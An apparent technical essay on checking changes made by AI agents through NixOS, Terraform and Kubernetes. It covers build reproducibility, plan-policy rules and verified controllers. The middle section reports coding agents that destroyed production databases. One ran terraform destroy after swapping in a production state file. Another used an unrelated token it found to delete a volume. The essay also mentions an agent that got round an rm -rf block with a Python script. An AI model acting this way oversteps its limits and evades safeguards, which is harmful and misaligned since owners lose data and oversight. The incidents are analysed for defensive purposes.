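The activation script is ordinary shell code that runs with administrator rights, and any module can add to it through `system.activationScripts`. NixOS runs the script at every boot and after every switch. If an agent added the line `echo "port=8080" >> /etc/web.conf`, the file would grow each time, and a rollback wouldn't remove the extra lines. Build scripts are also shell code, but the sandbox confines them. A reviewer should look for code that runs during activation or when a service starts, and treat it like a `shell` task in Ansible.

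### How often builds are identical

A store path shows what went into a build, but two builds with the same inputs can produce different files if, for example, the compiler inserts the date. This makes tampering harder to detect. If several independent builders get identical files, an attacker would have to compromise all of them to insert a manipulated program undetected. Zwinger gives the example of a shared machine where Alice downloads a manipulated package from a server she trusts. Bob trusts only a different server, but when he asks for the same package, Nix finds its store path already occupied and gives him Alice's copy.

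Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, measured how often rebuilding a Nix package produces identical files. They took 17 snapshots of Nix's main package collection from 2017 to 2023, ran 709,816 package builds and compared the results with the files the project originally published. In every snapshot, more than 99 percent of the packages could still be built. The share that matched bit for bit tended to rise, and ranged from 69 to 91 percent apart from a dip in 2020. In the latest snapshot, about 9.4 percent of packages didn't match.

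The dip came from a change in one tool, pip, which installs Python packages. The change reduced the share of identical Python builds to 6 percent in June 2020. That share had risen to 98 percent by April 2023, while the share for Haskell packages stayed at around 60 percent. Of the packages whose differences the researchers could analyse, 14.8 percent contained a build date. Their four automatic checks, including the one for dates, explained only 19.7 percent of the cases, so the cause of most mismatches remains unknown.

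Malka and colleagues downloaded each package's dependencies from the project's server instead of rebuilding them, so their figures apply to individual packages, not to a whole system rebuilt from source. Most differences are probably harmless. When Dolstra and colleagues built 485 items on two machines, 3.4 percent of the regular files differed, mostly because of timestamps, and they never noticed any effect on how the programs behaved. But a checker that rejects every mismatch would reject roughly one package in ten, usually for reasons unrelated to tampering.

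### Agents that write Nix packages

*Vibenix* (Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes Nix packages. The agent starts from a template, tries to build the package, reads the error log, edits the description and tries again. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it produced a package that built in 95.3 percent of 466 tasks. An older tool that used the same model but made only one attempt succeeded in 5.6 percent of the 427 tasks it could run. The sandbox probably helps, because a missing dependency causes an error that the agent can read and fix.

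A successful build doesn't mean that the program works. The researchers inspected 100 packages by hand and found that only 47 percent worked properly. They then let the model run each package in a virtual machine, criticise the result and revise the description up to three times. This raised the figure to 82 percent and more than doubled the cost, to 33 cents per package. One typical mistake was a description that wrongly defined a Python library as an application, which Nix then built exactly as described.

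This improvement did not show up in automatic tests. When Monis and colleagues ran the checks that human maintainers had written for the same packages, the pass rate was 86 percent without the revisions and 85 percent with them. They suspect that some faulty packages used the wrong build function, which skipped some of the checks. If so, an agent can pass a test by accident because its description prevents the test from running.

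The agent also updated existing packages, and 87.6 percent of 267 updates built successfully. Both sets of tasks were easier than average because the researchers left out packages that needed changes to several files. The model they used is far from the strongest available in 2026. Each task also involved only one package, and no comparable measurements turned up for agents that write whole NixOS configurations, where a forgotten line can shut down a service.

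## Terraform, where a plan is shown before anything changes

NixOS builds a new system next to the old one, then switches to it. This approach is rarely practical for the servers, networks and databases that Terraform manages, because a second copy costs money and a second database starts out empty. Terraform therefore changes the existing objects, but first computes a plan that a person or a program can read.

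### Three records of the same infrastructure

Terraform works with three versions of the infrastructure. The description lists the resources that should exist. The *state file* records which real object corresponds to each entry in the description, and the attributes that object had when Terraform last read them. The third is the cloud itself, which Terraform reaches through plug-ins called providers.

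According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes of Terraform had no state file and found their objects by tags, which are labels attached to each object in the cloud. But some clouds and many kinds of resource don't support tags. The state file also stores the dependencies between objects. If someone deletes a server and its network from the description, the description no longer shows that the server must be deleted first, so Terraform gets the order from the state file.

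A normal run has five steps:

1. *Refresh.* Terraform asks the cloud for the current attributes of every object in the state file.
2. *Compare.* It compares the result with the description.
3. *Plan.* It works out which operations would remove the differences.
4. *Order.* It sorts these by their dependencies. Independent operations can run in parallel, by default up to ten at a time.
5. *Apply.* It carries out the operations and records the results in the state file.

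Suppose the description asks for four small machines, `web-1` to `web-4`. The state file lists only the first three, because an agent has just added the fourth to the description. Since the last run, a colleague has deleted `web-2` by hand, made `web-3` larger, and created a machine called `test`.

```
         description   state file   cloud     plan

web-1    small         small        small     no change
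web-2    small         small        -         create
web-3    small         small        large     change to small
web-4    small         -            -         create
test     -             -            small     (not listed)

Plan: 2 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Terraform would undo the resizing, even if the colleague had a good reason for it. The machine `test` doesn't appear because a refresh covers only objects in the state file. A plan without changes therefore shows only that the managed resources match the description. An agent could still have created other machines through direct calls to the cloud.

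Ansible leaves an omitted item alone, and NixOS returns it to its default. Terraform deletes an omitted object if the state file lists it and otherwise leaves it alone. An agent that accidentally drops the entry for `web-1` from the configuration therefore gets a plan to destroy a running machine, while `test` is safe because it never had an entry.

Now delete the state file and run Terraform again. It has no objects to ask the cloud about, so all four entries look new:

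```
Plan: 4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Applying this plan creates four machines in addition to the three already running. The cloud distinguishes machines by their ID, so it accepts a second `web-1`. (For objects that need a unique name, the creation fails instead.) The old `web-1` and `web-3` keep running and costing money, and they don't appear in any later plan. A reviewer who looks only for deletions would find nothing wrong.

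Terraform is thus idempotent only if the state file survives from one run to the next. Without it, every run adds four more machines, just as the `echo` command added a line to the settings file each time. By default, Terraform keeps the file in the folder where it runs, so an agent in a temporary container loses the file along with the container. HashiCorp recommends keeping it in shared remote storage that can lock it during a run. A missing state file preceded the deletion of a production database at DataTalks.Club, a provider of online courses. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* describes two versions of Terraform in which some runs made none of the planned changes, reported success and saved an empty state file.

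Refreshing the state takes hundreds of milliseconds per object, so organisations with many resources often skip it with `-refresh=false`. In the example, Terraform would then rely on the state file's outdated entries for `web-2` and `web-3` and plan only one addition. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that such a plan can be incomplete or wrong. A checker should therefore compute the plan itself instead of accepting a file from the agent.

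### Rules for plans

Terraform can convert a saved plan to JSON, a text format that programs read easily. The entry for `web-3` looks like this, with most attributes left out:

```
{
  "address": "aws_instance.web-3",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["update"],
    "before": {"instance_type": "t3.large"},
    "after":  {"instance_type": "t3.small"}
  }
}
```

A rule against deleting databases needs only the resource's type and its list of actions. As HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains, a replacement appears as a deletion plus a creation, so a search for "delete" finds replacements too. A rule that requires encryption checks the values under `after`. HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* includes rules that reject databases larger than 128 GB and firewall openings to the whole internet.

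A program can also limit the size of a change. The tutorial for Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates such rules, gives each operation a number of points and approves a plan automatically if the total is below 30:

```
                            delete   create   change

server                        10        1        1
auto-scaling group           100       10        1
```

An auto-scaling group is a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes. A plan that creates three groups and one server scores 31, so a person has to review it.

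The same tutorial shows how easily a rule can miss something. Its rule assigns points only to these two types, so a plan that deletes a database scores zero and passes. The rule is also meant to reject any change to access rights, but it looks for resources of the exact type `aws_iam`, while Amazon's types have longer names such as `aws_iam_role`. A rule for real use should reject types it doesn't recognise. *ControlsDSL*, by Rungta, Schliep and colleagues, describes a language from Amazon for rules about cloud resources. The language is deliberately restricted so that a solver can generate test cases for a rule and check whether two versions of it are equivalent, which is hard to do for rules written in Python or Java.

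Applying the same rules to a shell script would require working out which requests the script will send. No program can do this for every script, and a script may download some of its commands while it runs. An alternative is to restrict access rights. If the agent's account isn't allowed to delete databases, the cloud refuses the request whether it comes from a script or from Terraform. For that rule, access rights are the better protection, because they also work when the agent bypasses the plan. But the cloud checks each request as it arrives, when earlier ones may already have taken effect. A checker that has the whole plan can reject 40 deletions before the first one happens.

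Terraform can also run scripts. A *provisioner* runs commands when Terraform creates or destroys a resource, and the plan doesn't predict what those commands will do. The JSON output lists provisioners, so a checker can treat them like `shell` tasks in Ansible. An `external` data source can run a program while Terraform is computing the plan, so if an agent wrote the description, it is safer to compute the plan in a sandbox with read-only access to the cloud.

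### When one edited line destroys a database

Suppose the encryption rule rejects a customer database on Amazon's cloud, and the agent responds by setting `storage_encrypted = true`. Amazon can't encrypt the storage of an existing database of this type in place. Terraform therefore plans to destroy the database and create a new one:

```
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.customers",
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update",
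  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
  }
}
```

The new database matches the description exactly, with the right name, size and encrypted storage, but it contains no customer records. It passes the encryption rule, and only the rule against deletions would stop the plan. The entry under `replace_paths` identifies the attribute that forces the replacement, which helps the reviewer because the edit itself looks harmless. Renaming an entry in the description can also cause Terraform to delete and recreate the object, unless the author specifies that it has moved.

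HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* describes settings that change this behaviour. With `create_before_destroy`, Terraform creates the replacement before it destroys the old object. This can keep a website available while Terraform replaces its servers, but it doesn't copy any data. With `prevent_destroy`, Terraform rejects every plan that would destroy the object.

The second setting, `prevent_destroy`, applies only while the database's entry is in the description, because Terraform doesn't store the setting in the state file. If an agent deletes the whole entry, it also removes the protection, and Terraform plans to destroy the database. HashiCorp recommends `prevent_destroy` against accidental replacement, and it works well for that, but it offers little protection against an agent that can edit the file containing it.

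Amazon's databases also have deletion protection that the cloud stores and enforces, so it still applies if the entry is lost. An agent with enough rights can switch it off in one change and delete the database in the next. But if the agent works through Terraform, the first change appears in a plan, where a rule can reject it.

Nelson Elhage, a software engineer, goes further and proposes using two engines for the same description. One would build test environments from scratch. The other would manage production systems and stop with an error whenever a change required a destructive operation. A rule that rejects every plan containing "delete" would work much like the second engine. It would also block routine work, such as removing a server nobody needs, so someone would need a way to approve exceptions.

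### Learning what the cloud will refuse

A plan can pass all these rules and still fail because the cloud rejects a request. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for example, a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region. Terraform accepts a description that puts them in different regions, creates the card, and then gets an error when it tries to create the machine.

Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, built a tool called Zodiac that finds such requirements automatically. Zodiac first searched about 6,000 public Terraform projects for regularities that fit one of 84 templates, such as "if A is connected to B, both have the same value for this attribute". This produced about 9,800 candidate rules of the form "if X, then Y". Zodiac then calculated two numbers for each:

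confidence = P(Y | X)

lift = P(Y | X) / P(Y)

Confidence is the share of cases with X that also have Y. It can be high even when X and Y are unrelated. If 95 percent of all machines have some setting that has nothing to do with network cards, about 95 percent of the machines with a network card will have it too, and the lift will be 1. Zodiac discarded about 5,600 candidates because one of the numbers was too low. It also used GPT-4 to fill in limits that rarely appear in public projects, such as how many network cards a certain size of machine can have.

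Zodiac tested the remaining candidates in Azure. For each one, it took a description that obeyed the rule and used a solver to find a small change that broke this rule and, as far as possible, no other. It kept the rule if the original deployed and the changed version did not. Of the 539 rules that passed, 29 turned out to be wrong, which left 510 rules for 52 types of resource. One of the wrong rules required every virtual machine to name a source image. Hardly any of the projects used the option that makes an image unnecessary, so Zodiac had no counterexample.

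Qiu and colleagues generated about 500 descriptions that each violated a rule. Terraform's validation command flagged only 11.74 percent of them, mostly because of general syntax problems. In 74.94 percent of the failures, the error appeared when Terraform tried to create the resource in the cloud, after a reviewer would already have approved the plan. In the worst case, fixing one violation means rebuilding resources of about seven types on average.

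Zodiac found violations of its rules in 85 of about 4,200 projects, or 2 percent, and in four official examples for Terraform's Azure plug-in. A low rate was to be expected, because Zodiac learned its rules from largely the same projects and kept the rules that most projects satisfied. The 2 percent is therefore not a good estimate of how often descriptions written by agents would violate the rules. An agent could still use the rules to correct its description before deploying it.

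### What can go wrong after approval

Some values, such as a machine's network address, don't exist until the cloud has created the object, so the plan marks them as unknown. An unknown encryption setting gets past the rule "reject if encryption is off" but is stopped by "reject unless encryption is on". Terraform can also check a condition after creating an object and, if the check fails, hold back everything that depends on that object, but by then the unencrypted disk already exists. Unknown values can also make a plan list changes that Terraform doesn't make. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that lists two changes when Terraform makes only one, because a value it had to read again hadn't changed.

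Plug-ins can cause errors too. If the plug-in that manages HashiCorp's own cloud service isn't allowed to read existing resources, Terraform may propose to create them again, according to HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise that manages tfe provider*. It is sensible to give Terraform read-only access when it computes plans, but that access has to cover everything in the state file. An older edition of the documentation, HashiCorp's *Resource Lifecycle*, requires plug-ins to make the planned change and do nothing else, but a program that checks only the plan can't confirm that they comply.

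The case for descriptions rests partly on the hope that engineers can verify one engine for all of them, which hasn't happened for Terraform. *State Reconciliation Defects in Infrastructure as Code* (2024) examined 5,110 defects in how infrastructure-as-code tools query and compare the state of infrastructure. In *Metamorphic Testing for IaC Engines*, Spielmann, Zakhour and colleagues note that earlier research mostly looked for mistakes in descriptions and paid little attention to the engines. Their method, metamorphic testing, runs a program on related inputs and checks whether the results are related as they should be. It can find faults in an engine but can't prove that none remain.

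The infrastructure may also change between approval and execution. If a reviewer approves a plan and the agent then runs a plain `terraform apply`, Terraform computes a new plan, which may be different. To avoid this, the agent can save the plan to a file and apply that file after the review. The file may contain passwords in readable form, so it needs protection. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed in the meantime. A reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that Terraform compares a serial number, which goes up with each new version of the state file. This check detects changes from other Terraform runs, but it misses a machine that a colleague deleted by hand, because that leaves the state file unchanged.

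Even when everything works, Terraform sometimes needs more than one round of planning and applying. The JSON output has a field called `complete`, which is false if Terraform will probably need at least one more round. In the notation used earlier, k is then greater than 1, and a checker has to inspect every round's plan.

If an operation fails partway through, Terraform reports the error, records what it has changed and exits. It doesn't undo the completed operations. In the forum thread *Terraform Apply*, a user had planned 250 new resources and ran into errors after about 50. The resources Terraform had already created stayed in the cloud. Because the state file lists them, the next run can continue from there. But until someone fixes the cause, the system is in an intermediate state that nobody reviewed.

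To undo a change, an administrator has to restore the earlier description or an earlier version of the state file, as HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* explains. As with a NixOS rollback, applying the earlier description brings back settings but not data, which has to come from a backup.

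## Two deleted databases, one through Terraform and one through a direct call

In February 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club with one Terraform command. Two months later, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. It did so with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Terraform computes a list of deletions before it starts, whereas Railway's interface deleted the data immediately.

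### The right state file at the wrong time

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club and teaches Terraform in its courses. His course platform ran on Amazon's cloud, and its database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On the evening of 26 February he set out to add a second, unrelated website. As Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate. He added it to the existing Terraform project anyway, to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month by sharing a private network.

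Grigorev was working on a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he had assumed the file was in Amazon's shared storage. Without it, Terraform planned to create all of the roughly one hundred resources again. He had expected five or six and saw that something was wrong. But he had started the agent in a mode that skips requests for permission, so the agent was already applying the plan when he stopped it.

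That plan would have passed a rule against deletions because it only added resources. A limit on the size of a change, like the one in Open Policy Agent's tutorial, would have caught it.

Grigorev then told the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool, show him the list and delete only those. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, copied the archive across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. Without Grigorev noticing, the agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the production state file replaced the one that listed the duplicates.

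Some of the duplicates didn't delete cleanly, so the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, arguing that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more simply. This would have been true a few minutes earlier, but the command deletes every object in the state file, and the state file now listed production. Grigorev says in his post that he didn't stop the agent, and in the interview he describes agreeing with it. Terraform deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application.

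```
                    state file lists     what Terraform would show

first plan          nothing              about 100 to add

apply stopped       duplicates created   the remaining resources
                    so far               to add

cleanup by          duplicates           nothing, because the calls
direct calls                             bypass Terraform

archive unpacked    production           normal plan: the new site

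to add

destroy plan: all of

production to delete
```

Grigorev saw the hundred additions himself; the other entries in the right-hand column follow from how Terraform works. The last row matters most. With the production state file back in place, an ordinary `terraform apply` would probably have left production alone and added the new site, because the description still included the production database. For `terraform destroy`, D instead contains the states in which nothing listed in the state file exists. Terraform correctly reached a state in D, but Grigorev's W contained the states in which production was running and the duplicates were gone.

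Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but if it had stayed missing, `terraform destroy` would have removed only the duplicates. The database was lost because the real state file was restored after the decision to clean up but before the command ran.

Terraform normally prints the list of deletions and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline refers to an auto-approve command, which skips the wait. If he had read the list, he might still have accepted it, because he was expecting deletions. The duplicates came from the same description as the originals, so a network and its copy have the same address in a plan and differ in their IDs. If the database had a fixed name, seeing it in the list would have been the clearest warning, because Amazon wouldn't have allowed a duplicate with that name. A program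 with a rule against deleting databases would have stopped the command whatever Grigorev was expecting. The check that rejects a saved plan once the state file has changed would also have stopped it, if the agent had saved its destroy plan before unpacking the archive.

The agent was in the best position to notice the swap, since it had unpacked the archive and then proposed the command. Grigorev knew what the archive contained but thought the cleanup had finished.

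### Getting the data back from Amazon

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because Amazon made a snapshot of the database every night at two. The log showed that the latest one had been made, but he couldn't open it. Amazon's support staff told him that the deletion request had covered the snapshots too. Even a careful reader of the plan could have missed this, because Amazon creates these snapshots itself and the state file has no separate entries for them.

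Grigorev upgraded to a support contract that added about 10 percent to his bill. Support replied within 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account. Amazon restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. While he waited, he rebuilt other parts of the platform fairly quickly with Terraform.

He then moved the state file to shared storage and switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud. That night, Terraform's `prevent_destroy` would have rejected the whole operation before it began, whereas Amazon's protection would have saved the database but might have let Terraform delete other objects first. Grigorev also keeps backups outside Terraform. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works.

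Grigorev no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands or write files. He reads each plan and executes it himself, much as advocates of infrastructure code propose. He has also given the new website its own Terraform project. In the interview he says that an agent shouldn't have access to production at all, but he still uses one Amazon account for everything because separate accounts would be too much overhead for one person.

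### One request to Railway

PocketOS lost its database on Friday, 24 April. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published his account the next day, while the data was still missing. Jer Crane is the company's founder. He writes that the agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk. For this it needed a token, a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The core of the request was short:

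```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The request doesn't include the name of an environment, database or customer. Someone asked to approve the request as written couldn't have told whether the volume belonged to staging or production. A useful preview would have had to look up the ID and list what depended on the volume.

When asked why it had done this, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is weak evidence of what led to the request, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards and may produce one that is plausible but wrong. Commenters on Hacker News inferred that staging and production shared the volume. If so, a token limited to staging might have been enough to delete the volume.

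Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the request and the source of the token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, he writes that Railway kept volumes for 48 hours after they were deleted through its dashboard, but deletion requests sent directly to its API took effect immediately. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained the same difference to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did.

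Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token has full rights. Abdelwahab says that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that its process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to get. Both have a point, because the narrower tokens he describes limit where a program can act, but he mentions none that permits only changes to domains.

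Reports of the damage differ because Crane wrote his post before the recovery. The newest backup he could restore was three months old, so he wrote that three months of reservations were gone. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes both this and his later statement that the data had been recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say Railway restored the data. This took 30 minutes from when the two got in touch, about two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has "all their data" back, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) more cautiously says "apparently in full". The evidence for a complete recovery comes from the two companies, but they agree on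 it despite having been in open dispute.

The copy came from backups that Railway keeps elsewhere in case of a disaster. Other customers can't rely on them. The customer in nouvic's *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance* (2026) lost a database at around the same time and asked for snapshots, but was told that Railway doesn't offer any at that level. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both got their data back from copies they hadn't arranged and couldn't see.

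Railway now also holds volumes for 48 hours after a direct deletion request. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer kept repeating deletions because the volume still appeared in every listing. The requests had worked, but the 48 hours had not yet passed. An agent that compares actual with desired state may also keep trying unless it distinguishes "still exists" from "due for deletion".

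### Which checks would have helped

Both deletions were idempotent, but that was no protection, because the first run did all the damage.

The two cases differ more when it comes to checks:

```
Would it have saved       DataTalks.Club          PocketOS
the database?

person reads the plan     probably                no, there was no plan

rule against deleting     yes                     no, the request
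databases in plans                                didn't go through one

credentials that can't    yes                     yes
delete stored data

protection or delay       yes, unless the agent   a delay would have
set by the host           switched it off         allowed an undo
```

The DataTalks.Club case supports the claim that plans make changes easier to check, but only if something stops the engine from applying them until the check is done. Grigorev spotted the problem with the first plan within moments, but the agent acted before he did.

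PocketOS would have gained little from Terraform alone. If the agent had tried to delete the volume by editing a description, the plan would have listed one deletion. But the token would still have been in the file, and the agent could have used it to send the same request.

A direct interface can also offer a preview. Railway's dashboard collects changes and shows them for review before they take effect. In the Hacker News discussion, one engineer describes building interfaces that respond to a dangerous request with a list of the affected objects and a random code. Only a second request with that code makes the change, and the code becomes invalid if the objects change in the meantime. This provides much of what a saved Terraform plan does, without any description of an end state.

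Other commenters objected that an agent would send the second request itself. Grigorev's experience supports this objection, since Terraform's confirmation prompt didn't help once the command was approved automatically. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one by text message. That would work for deleting a production volume, which happens rarely, but would be a nuisance for test environments that programs create and remove all day.

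Terraform also made the larger deletion easier. The agent had been slowed down by resources it couldn't delete with direct calls. `terraform destroy` had the ID of every object and could work out the order to delete them in. An engine that can build a whole platform from a description can usually delete it with one command, so the right to run that command deserves more protection than the right to change a setting.

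### Causes that have nothing to do with descriptions

In both cases the agent had credentials that were far too broad for its task. Claude Code needed to add a website, but its credentials also let it delete the course database. The Cursor agent was working on staging and found a token for the whole account. A shell script, a direct call or a Terraform run with the same credentials would have had the same rights. Grigorev doubts that blocking particular commands is enough. He mentions a post about an agent that wasn't allowed to run `rm -rf`, so it wrote a Python program to delete the files.

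Both companies had backups that disappeared from view with the data. Crane says Railway stored his company's backups in the same volume as the data, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. An independent copy wouldn't have prevented either outage, but the founders wouldn't have had to wait for their providers. Neither database was protected against deletion at the time. Amazon offered deletion protection, but Grigorev hadn't switched it on, and Railway's delay on deletions didn't apply to the interface the agent used.

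Two incidents can't show whether agents lose data more often with Terraform or with direct calls. Both are known in detail because the founders wrote about them, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Cases where agents cleaned up duplicates without trouble weren't reported, so we don't know the total number of attempts with either method.

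## Kubernetes controllers proved to reach the declared state

Terraform compares its description with the cloud when someone runs it, and then exits. If a server fails an hour later, Terraform does nothing until the next run. A Kubernetes controller repeats the comparison for as long as the description exists. Three such controllers, unlike Terraform, have also been mathematically proved to reach the described state from any starting point.

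### Three copies, whatever was there before

Kubernetes users call their descriptions manifests, as Puppet users do. This one asks for three copies, or *replicas*, of a web service (most details left out):

```
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: web
spec:
  replicas: 3
```

Each replica runs in a *pod*, a group of one or more containers that share resources. A central data store holds the manifest and a record, called an *object*, for every pod, machine and network service. Controllers read and change these objects through a program called the API server.

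Several controllers handle the request in turn, as Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUBEDIRECT*, describe. The Deployment controller selects the right version of the service and writes the number 3 into another object, a ReplicaSet. The ReplicaSet controller counts the pods and corrects the number. The scheduler assigns each new pod to a machine, and a program on that machine starts the containers. The counting step looks like this:

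```
pods found     action

0              create 3
2              create 1
3              none
5              delete 2
```

The controller's action depends only on the current number of pods, not on the events that led to it. If a controller instead started one new pod each time it received a message that a pod had crashed, it would miss any message that arrived while it was restarting, and the service would stay one pod short permanently.

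Kubernetes doesn't guarantee that a controller sees every change. Programmers therefore have to make controllers *level-triggered*, meaning able to work from any current state towards any described one without knowing the history. Burgess defended much the same idea against Traugott and Brown's method of replaying a journal of changes.

### A crash between two steps

It is easy to break this rule by accident. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Anvil*, give the example of a controller for ZooKeeper, a service that helps programs on different machines coordinate. To set up three ZooKeeper servers, the controller creates three objects: a network service, a *config map* with the settings, and a *stateful set*, which makes Kubernetes run the servers and give each one a disk. One faulty version works like this:

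```
if the service doesn't exist:
    create the service
    create the config map
create the stateful set
```

Now suppose the controller crashes just after it has created the service. Kubernetes restarts it, and it begins again from the top:

```
                      service    config map    stateful set

start                 -          -             -
first run, crash      exists     -             -
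second run            exists     -             exists
every later run       exists     -             exists
```

The second run finds the service and skips both lines under the condition, so the config map stays missing however often the controller runs. Like the Chef configuration for Tomcat, this code works unless a run stops between two particular steps. The programmer can fix it by checking for each object separately.

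Tests have trouble finding such bugs because the controller never does anything visibly wrong. Sun, Gu and colleagues (2024), in a shorter article also called *Anvil*, point out that a test can't distinguish a controller that will never finish from one that is slow. Any time limit the tester chooses may be too short. A proof doesn't have this problem, but it needs an exact definition of what the controller should achieve.

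### Reaching the state and staying there

The definition that Sun and colleagues use is called *eventually stable reconciliation*:

∀d. □(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

The symbols have these meanings:

```
∀d           for every description d
desire(d)    d is the description currently in force
match(d)     the current state of the cluster matches d
□P           P is true now and at every later moment
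◇P           P is true now or at some later moment
P ⇒ Q        if P is true, then Q is true
```

The left side, □desire(d), means that nobody changes the description any more. The right side, ◇□match(d), means that the cluster eventually matches d and continues to match it. The outer □ means that the whole statement holds at every moment of a run, so the controller has to reach the described state whatever happened earlier.

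The following runs all start with no pods, and the manifest asks for three throughout. Each row shows the number of pods over time, and the last two values of each row repeat for ever:

```
time      0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7

run A     0   1   3   2   3   3   3   3     satisfies the property
run B     0   1   2   2   2   2   2   2     never reaches three
run C     0   1   3   2   3   2   3   2     never stays at three
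```

In run A, a pod crashes at time 3 and the controller replaces it, which the property allows. The order of the two symbols matters because run C satisfies the reversed formula, □◇match(d), which requires only that the cluster always matches again at some later time.

Sun and colleagues found a real case of run C while verifying a controller for RabbitMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. A naming rule they had adopted from the official RabbitMQ controller could give the network services of two separate clusters the same name. The controller then kept rewriting the shared service to suit one cluster and then the other.

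Eventually stable reconciliation sets no time limit, so a controller that takes a year to reach the declared state satisfies it. The earlier definition of convergence was stricter, because it required a number k of runs that is enough for every starting state. An operator who needs the service back within five minutes has to measure recovery time separately.

If the description keeps changing forever, the condition on the left is never true, and the formula holds whatever the controller does. An agent that rewrites a manifest every few seconds therefore gets no guarantee. In practice the property is more useful than this suggests, because the controller can't detect whether a description is the last one. It has to work towards each description as if it were final, so it should reach any description that stays unchanged for long enough.

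The property must hold for every d, so it would be false if a controller's language allowed a description with no acceptable end state, like the Puppet manifest that required the Go compiler but forbade Perl. The controller's developers would have to rule out such descriptions or add a condition to the theorem. Sun and colleagues ran into a related problem with ZooKeeper. Their controller tried to change parts of a stateful set that Kubernetes doesn't allow anyone to change after creation. Kubernetes rejected each request, so the controller never finished.

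### How the proof works

Anvil is a framework for writing controllers in Rust and proving properties of them. The developer writes the controller as a sequence of small steps, each of which sends at most one request. Anvil supplies a model of the controller's environment, including a network that can deliver messages in any order, the API server, some of Kubernetes' built-in controllers, and users who can change the description at any time. In this model, the controller can crash at any point and lose everything in memory, and any of its requests can fail.

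The developer then proves that the Rust code behaves like an abstract version of the controller, and that the abstract version satisfies the property in the modelled environment. A program called Verus checks both proofs, so the result applies to the code that runs.

The proof has to assume some limit on crashes, because a controller that crashes at every step never completes anything. A theorem that allowed only one crash would be true but of little use. Sun and colleagues assume that any number of faults can occur but that they eventually stop. Faults in a real cluster never stop for good, but the reasoning about changing descriptions applies here too. The controller can't tell which crash is the last, so it has to be able to recover from each one, given enough time before the next fault.

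The proof has two parts:

1. The environment eventually becomes quiet, meaning that faults have stopped, no other controller interferes, and the description no longer changes.
2. In a quiet environment, the controller brings the cluster from any state to one that matches the description, and keeps it there.

The first part is mostly routine, except that a controller can crash and leave an outdated request in the network. Suppose a manifest specifies five servers, and the controller sends the request and then crashes. A user then changes the number to three. The restarted controller requests three servers while the old request for five is still travelling through the network, and the two conflict. The developers therefore have to prove that every request based on an old description eventually disappears from the network.

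For the second part, the controller could be at any step when the environment becomes quiet, and examining each one would be tedious. Sun and colleagues instead prove that the current run through the loop ends, that a new one then starts, and that a run from the beginning creates or corrects every object. The faulty ZooKeeper controller would fail the last of these because a complete run doesn't create the config map when the service exists and the config map doesn't. They also prove that no possible next action takes the cluster out of the right state, so it stays there.

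### Three verified controllers

Sun and colleagues built controllers for ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and FluentBit, which collects logs and measurements from the machines in a cluster. The FluentBit controller has all the features of the official one, and the other two have the main features of widely used controllers. The proofs are several times as long as the code:

```
              lines of code    lines of proof    ratio

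ZooKeeper         1,134             8,352          7.4
RabbitMQ          1,598             7,228          4.5
FluentBit         1,208             8,395          6.9
```

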